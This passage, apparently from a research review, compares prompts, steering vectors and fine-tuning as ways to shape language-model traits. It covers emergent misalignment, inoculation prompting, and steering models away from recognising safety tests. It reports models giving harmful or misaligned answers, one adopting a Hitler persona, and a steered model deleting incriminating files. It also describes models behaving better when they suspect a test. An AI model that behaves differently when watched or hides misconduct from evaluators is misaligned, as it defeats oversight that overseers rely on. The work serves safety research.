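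However, the steered models did not behave exactly like the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning made the Gemma and Llama models slightly less likely to answer these requests, but vectors taken from the fine-tuned models made the original models much more likely to answer them. On a second benchmark, fine-tuning slightly increased how often both models answered. The fine-tuned models also put more unrequested code into their harmful answers than the steered models did. For Qwen3.5 27B, a measure of this was 40 out of 100 after fine-tuning and 11 with steering.

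The rate of harmful answers also depended on steering strength in a separate set of runs on Qwen3.5 27B. Adding the average difference at its natural size produced harmful answers only 0.3% of the time. The rate peaked at 37% at a strength of 2.5, and fell to zero at a strength of 5 only because the model had stopped making sense. If fine-tuning worked just by adding this average at the steered layers, the natural size should have been enough.

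These benchmarks also measure only whether a model complies with harmful requests. An emergently misaligned model can refuse such requests and still express harmful views in reply to an innocent question. The feature-steering experiments used open-ended questions, so they are better evidence that steering alone can cause emergent misalignment.

### Adding the vector during training

Another way to test whether two methods are equivalent is to add the vector during training. If a vector v has the same effect as a change to the weights, then training with v added should need to change the weights less. Suppose the training data requires a shift of 5 along v. If the researcher adds 3v throughout training, the weights need to supply only the remaining 2, so the trained model shifts by 2 instead of 5 once the vector is removed.

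This is the idea behind preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in *Persona Vectors*. The method pushes the model toward the unwanted trait, but only during training.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested it with vectors made by the original method. Without steering, training on sycophantic or hallucinated answers raised trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the trait score after training with the vector at a strength of 3, and how often attacks from the HarmBench benchmark got harmful answers from the trained model.

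| Model and trait | Trait score, with steering | Attack success, without steering | Attack success, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

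The vector replaced only part of what the weights would have learned. For hallucination in Llama, it replaced almost none of the trait but greatly reduced the model's willingness to give harmful answers. Training on hallucinated answers seems to weaken refusals, and the vector may have mainly counteracted that. Tests of general knowledge and coherence showed little change, so they would not have revealed this side effect. Each result comes from a single run, and another safety benchmark showed a smaller improvement for the hallucination vectors in the two Qwen models.

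Even a perfect result would be limited evidence about hidden states, because the training loss depends only on the model's outputs. Suppose the training data favours "Yes" and the researcher adds a logit bias of 3 to "Yes" during training. The weights then need to supply 3 less in log-odds, although the bias doesn't change any hidden state. The test can still show that the vector makes the training answers more likely and that the trained model has less of the trait afterwards.

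### Asking for the trait during training

A prompt can take the place of the vector. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When they put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model learned to use capitals but answered in English once they removed the prompt. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and two other datasets, though the model still learned to write insecure code.

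The meaning of the prompt matters, since a prompt that resembled an effective one but left out the unwanted behaviour did not work. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found that the more strongly a prompt produced the bad behaviour before training, the less of it remained afterwards. Both results fit the idea that the prompt shrinks the training signal, as a system prompt may also do for false facts.

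Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite a report that the technique cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning for production models. They also tested a third way to supply the trait, by changing the weights. They trained a LoRA on the unwanted trait alone and froze it, then trained a second LoRA on the real task with the frozen one attached. After training, they discarded the frozen one.

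A frozen LoRA of the same size with random weights made almost no difference. One trained on an unrelated trait helped somewhat, but much less than one trained on the right trait. The benefit therefore depends mostly on which trait the frozen LoRA produces, as it does with prompts.

Riché and colleagues also included three cases in which a prompt could not produce the trait before training. In one, the training answers were in French written in a cipher the model did not know, and the model was meant to learn French without the cipher. Prompting was among the worst methods in these cases, while steering worked in two and the LoRA worked in all three. Across all nine experiments, the LoRA methods gave the best trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

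The methods are therefore not fully interchangeable during training. A prompt can replace a weight change only if the model can already follow the prompt.

### When the unwanted trait comes back

Prompting during training often hides a trait instead of preventing the model from learning it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt. The trained model looked safe without a system prompt, but it gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". These instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

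Training on one dataset led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler in 31% of replies. After training under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most versions of the model almost never did so without a prompt, but did so nearly every time when the training prompt was restored. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in a substantial share of replies.

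The idea that the weights learn only what the prompt doesn't account for can't be complete, because the weights had learned the persona but tied it to a context. This happens partly because the training answers usually come from another model, so the prompt doesn't fully account for them. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written itself under the same prompt, similar and opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment. The exact training prompt still did, in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from a Qwen model.

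Hidden states help explain which prompts bring a trait back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen 2.5 models on harmful advice under the "malicious, evil" prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. For many other prompts, they recorded the hidden state just before the answer and calculated its cosine similarity to the average state in training.

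Answers were more misaligned when the hidden states were more similar, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Similarity between the texts of the prompts, measured by a separate program, correlated less strongly with misalignment, at 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, where the unwanted trait was writing in capitals, the correlations were at least 0.90 for hidden states and slightly negative for texts.

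Kwon and colleagues chose the layer where the hidden-state correlation was highest, an advantage the text measure did not have. They also didn't alter the states to see whether the trait would return. Still, the result suggests that a model can process two prompts similarly even if they look quite different to a reader.

### Different kinds of villain

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to play characters in general. If fine-tuning only moved the model along an "evil" direction, the result should resemble a model told to play an evil character. They asked four models to answer a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each model answered every question ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5.

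The models gave more extreme answers after training on insecure code. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. The models also became less consistent when answering the same question in the same role. A measure of this consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss comes from fine-tuning in general.

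The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when told to play toxic characters. The models fine-tuned on insecure code, answering without a role, mostly kept those ratings high. Prompting and fine-tuning therefore produced different moral profiles, at least for these characters.

Costa and Vicente found a related change inside Qwen3 235B. They recorded its hidden states for 1,000 characters and calculated the participation ratio,

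(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the states along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The ratio is 4 if the variance is spread equally over four directions and 1 if it lies along just one. At the last layer, it was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and about 7 percentage points of that drop did not occur with secure code. Averaged over all the layers, the extra drop was only about half a point, and there was only one training run of each kind.

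A fixed shift at the last layer would leave the ratio unchanged, so it can't explain the drop, but a vector added at an earlier layer might. Giving a steered model the character questionnaires would show whether steering causes the same drop.

Models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets also describe themselves differently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each model whether it was more like a safe AI system or a harmful one. Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice chose the harmful description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the safe one.

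The second group behaved no better. In ten attempts at each question, the model trained on security advice gave at least one harmful answer to 97% of the questions, and the model trained on legal advice to 92%. Weckauff and colleagues also showed the insecure-code model one of its own answers beside an alternative and had it pick the more typical one. It picked its own answer only 14% of the time when that answer was harmful, but 97% of the time when it was harmless.

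This seems to conflict with Bozoukov and colleagues' finding that a model trained on insecure code usually describes its code as insecure, but a model might report a specific habit without describing its whole character as harmful. In a preliminary analysis of hidden states, Weckauff and colleagues found that the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction for self-assessment, so moving a model's hidden state along the first needn't change how the model describes itself.

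### How much a shared direction explains

Researchers disagree about how general the harmful direction is. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different harmful datasets develop similar representations, and Weckauff and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one model's hidden states also worked on other models. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found no general misalignment direction that transfers between models. These findings may conflict partly because a direction that can be used to detect harmful behaviour in several models does not necessarily cause it in all of them when used for steering.

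Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions that were closer to their training data. They measured how far each test question was from the average training example in the original model's representations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73. Telling a model to be evil did not produce the same pattern, so fine-tuning itself seems to make some of the misbehaviour depend on how much a question resembles the training data.

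Direct comparisons of prompted and fine-tuned states are rare. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer between the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B prompted to have a certain personality and those of a version fine-tuned to have it. But hidden states under any two conditions can have a lot in common, so a high similarity doesn't show that the prompt and the training changed the model in the same way. Suppose both states share a component of length 10, and the prompt and the training each add a component of length 3, at right angles to the shared one and to each other. The cosine between the states is 100/109, or about 0.92, even though the cosine between the two changes is 0. Subtracting the original model's state from both before comparing them would avoid this problem.

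A shared persona direction shows that prompting, steering and fine-tuning can affect the same causally important part of a model. This can justify using a vector made from prompts to detect a harmful change during training or to reduce it. The resulting models may still differ in other ways. For example, subtracting the vector from a model trained on insecure code might stop it from giving harmful advice but still leave it unable to play a character consistently.

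## Steering a model to believe it is not being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than it would with real users. Evaluators therefore sometimes steer a model away from recognising tests, and take what it then does as evidence of how it would act in ordinary use. For this to work, the steered state has to resemble the state that real use would produce, at least in the respects that affect the behaviour. ("Believe" is again shorthand, here for whatever internal state makes a model treat a situation as a test.)

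How often a model mentions tests unprompted is a poor measure of how often it recognises them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

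Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, describes a steering experiment on 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something wrong. Without steering, the model never misbehaved, and over 80% of the time it said it suspected a test. The researchers then steered against vectors related to recognising tests or fiction. Steering against any of these vectors made the model mention tests less often, and steering against some made it misbehave in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios, compared with about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests.

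### What the inference assumes

Using a steered model's behaviour to predict its behaviour in real use assumes that the vector removes the recognition of a test and changes nothing else that matters. Suppose the log-odds of misbehaving are −6 when a model recognises a test and −5 when it does not, so that the true rate in real use is about 0.7%. If the vector also weakens the model's caution, adding another 2.5, the log-odds become −2.5 and the steered model misbehaves 7.6% of the time. An evaluator who attributed the whole rise to the loss of test recognition would overestimate the real rate about elevenfold. A vector that made the model worse at planning could instead hide misbehaviour that real users would see.

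Anthropic considered whether its vectors mixed recognition of tests with ethics, but thought this less likely because the prompts used to make them did not mention good or bad behaviour. One example shows why the question is hard to settle. After steering, the model deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about it, which was unusual for its misbehaviour in such scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have led the model to take every available action without weighing the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning, and in either case the deletion would not show how the model treats real users.

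For the inference to work, steering has to produce the right behaviour for the right reason, but the steered state doesn't have to be one that a prompt could produce. With an ordinary model, nobody knows what the right behaviour is.

### A model whose deployed behaviour is known

Hua and colleagues avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) by training a model to behave differently in tests. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, the model adds type hints (notes on what kind of data each variable holds) to Python code during tests but not in deployment. The model also treats any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as a test. Steering the model toward deployment made it add fewer type hints.

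This design lets researchers check the inference because they know the deployed behaviour in advance. A steered model that leaves out the type hints matches the deployed model in that respect. If it keeps them, steering has failed, and an evaluator who relied on it would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Hua and colleagues took their vector from the model as it was before this training. In the trained model, the difference between test and deployment prompts could include a component for writing type hints, so subtracting it might remove the hints directly and leave the model's recognition of tests intact. The original model had not learned to link tests with type hints, so a vector from it is more likely to work by changing that recognition.

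Even complete success would be limited evidence. Type hints are one harmless habit that training tied to recognising tests, and a vector that switches off this habit might still change the model's caution or honesty. Steering might also remove type hints just by damaging the model's ability to write code.

### The same sentence as a prompt and as a vector

Donnelly and colleagues built a similar model from Qwen3.5-27B that adds a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognises a test. They trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that behave this way, a method others have used to implant false facts. Further training stopped the model from reasoning aloud about tests or the marker. The sign has no natural connection with tests and can appear in any kind of answer, not only in code.

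They made several vectors from 16 pairs of short prompts by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt described real use and the other described a test. They then compared the most effective vector with prompts. The table shows how often the marker appeared. In every column, the system prompt also told the model that it belonged to the fictional family.

| Questions or requests | No intervention | Told it is deployed | Told it is not being evaluated | Steered toward deployment |
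|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Telling the model that an enterprise customer was using it made little difference on exam questions. Donnelly and colleagues point out that this does not rule out a test, since a deployed model can still face one. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated almost eliminated the marker. Steering had an effect between those of the two statements, and on exam questions the model still behaved as if it were being tested nine times out of ten.

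The vector's effect is less uneven than it appears in percentages. The drop from 99.7% to 90.6% on exam questions is a fall of 3.5 in log-odds, slightly more than the fall of 3.0 on user conversations.

Another vector allows a more direct comparison between prompting and steering. It comes from the sentence "You are not currently being evaluated" and a sentence stating the opposite. As a prompt, the first sentence cut the marker below 1% on every benchmark. The best vector from the pair only lowered it from 98.2% to 80.5% on a set of yes-or-no questions, at the highest strength tested. The question sets differ, and stronger steering might have lowered it further. Still, the sentence seems to lower the marker much more as a prompt than its average effect on hidden states does as a vector.

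This may be partly because the sentence directly contradicts the condition in the rule the model learned. The model might treat it as an instruction to leave out the marker, whatever the question looks like. A model without such a rule might not treat the sentence as true, so this prompt may not work as well in ordinary safety tests.

Without steering, the marker appeared in 14.8% of the real conversations from WildChat. If these conversations represent real use, a steered rate near zero is too low. But some of the requests in WildChat look like tests, so the correct rate is uncertain.

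The marker also measures some kinds of recognition better than others. It appeared more often on questions that the original Qwen model had called test-like (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not on those where it had suspected the user of testing it (−0.09). Safety evaluators care more about such suspicion. Another trained model might give different results. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability findings on such models depend strongly on how researchers trained them.

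### Steering strength and stages of training

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used the same 16 prompt pairs to study six ordinary models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each model, the resulting direction separated benchmark questions from real conversations well above chance at the best layer. A judge model then rated each reply from 0 to 3 for how clearly it showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of unsteered replies scored 0.

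They steered four of the models. Steering toward "evaluation" raised the average score by up to 1.5 in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. Steering in the opposite direction, which is what evaluators need, could hardly lower the score because the unsteered averages were already below 0.1. The increases may overstate the change in recognition, because a vector made from prompts that mention evaluators and benchmarks could make the model use such words more often, much as a logit bias would. The section sign avoids this problem because it does not appear in the prompts used to make the vector.

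When steered at some layers, the fourth model, Qwen3 32B, returned empty replies once the added vector was about 0.8 times as long as an average hidden state. Heidari and colleagues sensibly left these cases out of their averages. An empty reply contains no type hints, no marker and no misbehaviour, so counting it would make steering look successful in one experiment and make the model look safe in another.

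Steering can also damage a model well before it stops answering. On 500 yes-or-no questions, Donnelly and colleagues lowered the marker rate from 98.1% to 46.6% with almost no loss of accuracy. A slightly stronger vector lowered it to 29.6%, but accuracy fell by 7.4 percentage points. It is unclear how much of the further drop in the marker rate comes from the model no longer recognising tests and how much from a general decline.

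Heidari and colleagues also compared vectors from different training stages of Olmo 3, which is relevant to whether a vector from an earlier version of a model can work on a later one. The vectors from the three later stages were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their cosine similarities with the base model's vector were much lower, at 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the larger one.

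Steering with similar directions can have different effects. In the smaller model, steering became more effective at every stage, as the paper's abstract states. In the larger one, contrary to the abstract, its effect was greatest in the base model, weakened after the first round of fine-tuning and partly recovered in the final reasoning version.

### Ruling out general damage

The usual control for damage is to steer with random vectors of the same length. Anthropic did this with ten random sparse autoencoder features, which reduced the model's talk of tests less than the chosen features did and produced no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the chosen features did not work just by disturbing the model.

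The random features are a weaker control for four of Anthropic's vectors. They had the same length as the other features, but these four vectors came from contrasting prompts and had different lengths. One of the four caused the file deletion described above. A random vector of the same length would be a better comparison for it.

Equal length may not be the right standard anyway, because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model to different degrees. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, match vectors by their side effects instead. They run the model on unrelated sentences and calculate

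K = average over the sentences of [sum over tokens of p₀ log(p₀ / p₁)]

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of each possible next token without and with steering. K is zero if steering leaves these predictions unchanged. They then adjust the strength of each vector until all have the same K.

In one experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward answering "I don't know". On questions where a model gave wrong and inconsistent answers, the vector raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points. Random directions with the same K raised it by 1 to 9 points, so part of the vector's effect was specific to its direction. With stronger steering, the random directions also changed uncertain answers far more than confident ones.

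A model that is close to misbehaving might do so when steered in almost any direction. Comparing vectors over a range of strengths therefore gives stronger evidence than finding that a few random vectors produce no misbehaviour at one strength. Sadeghi and Becker also caution that vectors that disturb the model equally on neutral text may not do so on the task. Evaluators can partly address this by checking that the steered model still does well on harmless tasks in the same format as the safety test.

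### Vectors that agree on one measure and not on another

All of Anthropic's vectors reduced talk of tests, but only some increased misbehaviour. An evaluator who tried only one vector could have concluded either that recognising a test affected the model's behaviour or that it did not. The results also varied by scenario. In a test about financial crimes, steering sometimes reduced talk of tests further, but the model never misbehaved.

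*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a mathematical reason to expect such ambiguity. For a small vector v, the output scores change by approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how the scores respond to small changes in the hidden state. If another vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect.

The argument is sound for one prompt if such an n exists. But J changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. The paper counts the directions along which hidden states vary over 200 prompts, and estimates from this count that most directions have no effect. The count does not measure J, and with 200 prompts it could not exceed 199.

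Its experiments show a looser kind of equivalence. Adding random vectors perpendicular to v barely changed the scores for traits such as formality and politeness, but it did change the model's next-token predictions. For formality in a Qwen model, v shifted the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length shifted them by another 40.9.

In the paper, two sentiment vectors for Llama 3.1 8B produced similar scores despite having a cosine of −0.54. If both had a real effect on sentiment, the part of one vector at right angles to the other would need to be strong enough to outweigh the part pointing the opposite way. The test compares the vectors with each other and not with the unsteered model, so neither may have had much effect.

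Steering vectors that score similarly on the measure used to check them can still affect the behaviour of interest differently. Evaluators can control for this by making several vectors with different prompts and methods, and reporting the results for all of them. If the rates of misbehaviour are similar, a side effect peculiar to one vector is less likely to explain them, though all the vectors could share a side effect.

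Averaging over models would also be risky. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reducing test awareness made some models safer and others less safe. Steering that works as intended may therefore increase or reduce misbehaviour.

### A direction that detects tests may not control the response to them

An evaluator might try to confirm that steering worked by measuring the steered state along the same direction. That check can't fail. If v is the direction for recognising tests and the evaluator subtracts αv from a state h, the new reading is

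(h − αv)·v = h·v − α|v|²

The reading falls by the same amount whether or not the model still treats the situation as a test.

Using a separate direction avoids this, but the direction that best detects a concept may not be one that controls it. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state both rise by 1 on average when a model faces a test. Other causes give the first a variance of 4 and the second a variance of only 0.25. If the two vary independently, the best linear detector weights each number by its average rise divided by its variance, giving (0.25, 4), so it relies almost entirely on the second number. If later layers use only the first number, steering along the detector's direction will have little effect, and steering along the difference of means, (1, 1), will work much better.

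Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between these two extremes. With Δ for the difference of means and Σ for the covariance of the hidden states within each group, they computed

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

and scaled w to length one. A small λ gives a direction suited to detection, and a very large one gives the difference of means. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, steering worked best closer to the difference of means than detection did.

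How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means at equal K, but for sentiment the two steered about equally well.

For test recognition too, a direction can steer a model well but be a poor detector. In the model with the section sign, the most effective steering vector predicted the marker no better than chance on three of four benchmarks. In the six ordinary models, steering along the direction changed the replies, but readings along it had a rank correlation below 0.19 with how much a reply showed awareness of a test. However, the best of ten detectors for the marker also steered the model toward deployment behavior almost as well as the best steering vector at the same strength.

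A low reading from a detector is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped recognising a test. Behaviour is better evidence, provided it is separate from the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. The type hints and the section sign provide such evidence, but only in models trained to produce them.

### When the model can detect the steering

Steering could also be evidence of a test if the model detects the steering, because ordinary users of a commercial model can't usually alter its hidden states.

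Fonseca Rivera and Africa (*Steering Awareness*, 2025) trained seven models to report whether a steering vector had been added to their activations and what concept it represented. On 121 concepts absent from the training data, the best model detected the vector 95.5% of the time and named the concept 71.2% of the time. None of the models reported a vector when there was none. Without the training, detection rates ranged from 0% to 8%.

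The trained models had not learned to detect every kind of interference. One missed 94% of random vectors and detected at most 9% of vectors whose directions were unlike those in its training, even when they had the same length. The concepts used were ones like London, so a vector that suppresses recognition of tests might be harder or easier to detect.

Detecting a vector did not help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models toward wrong answers, the trained versions gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because, at high steering strengths, the originals often produced nonsense, which did not count as the wrong answer, while the trained versions stayed fluent.

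Current models without such training seem unlikely to report steering, but a model could respond to it without reporting it. One control is to steer with a vector for an unrelated concept, chosen so that the model is about equally likely to notice the steering. If this vector changes the model's behaviour in the safety test as much as the vector meant to stop it recognising tests, the change may be a response to the steering itself.
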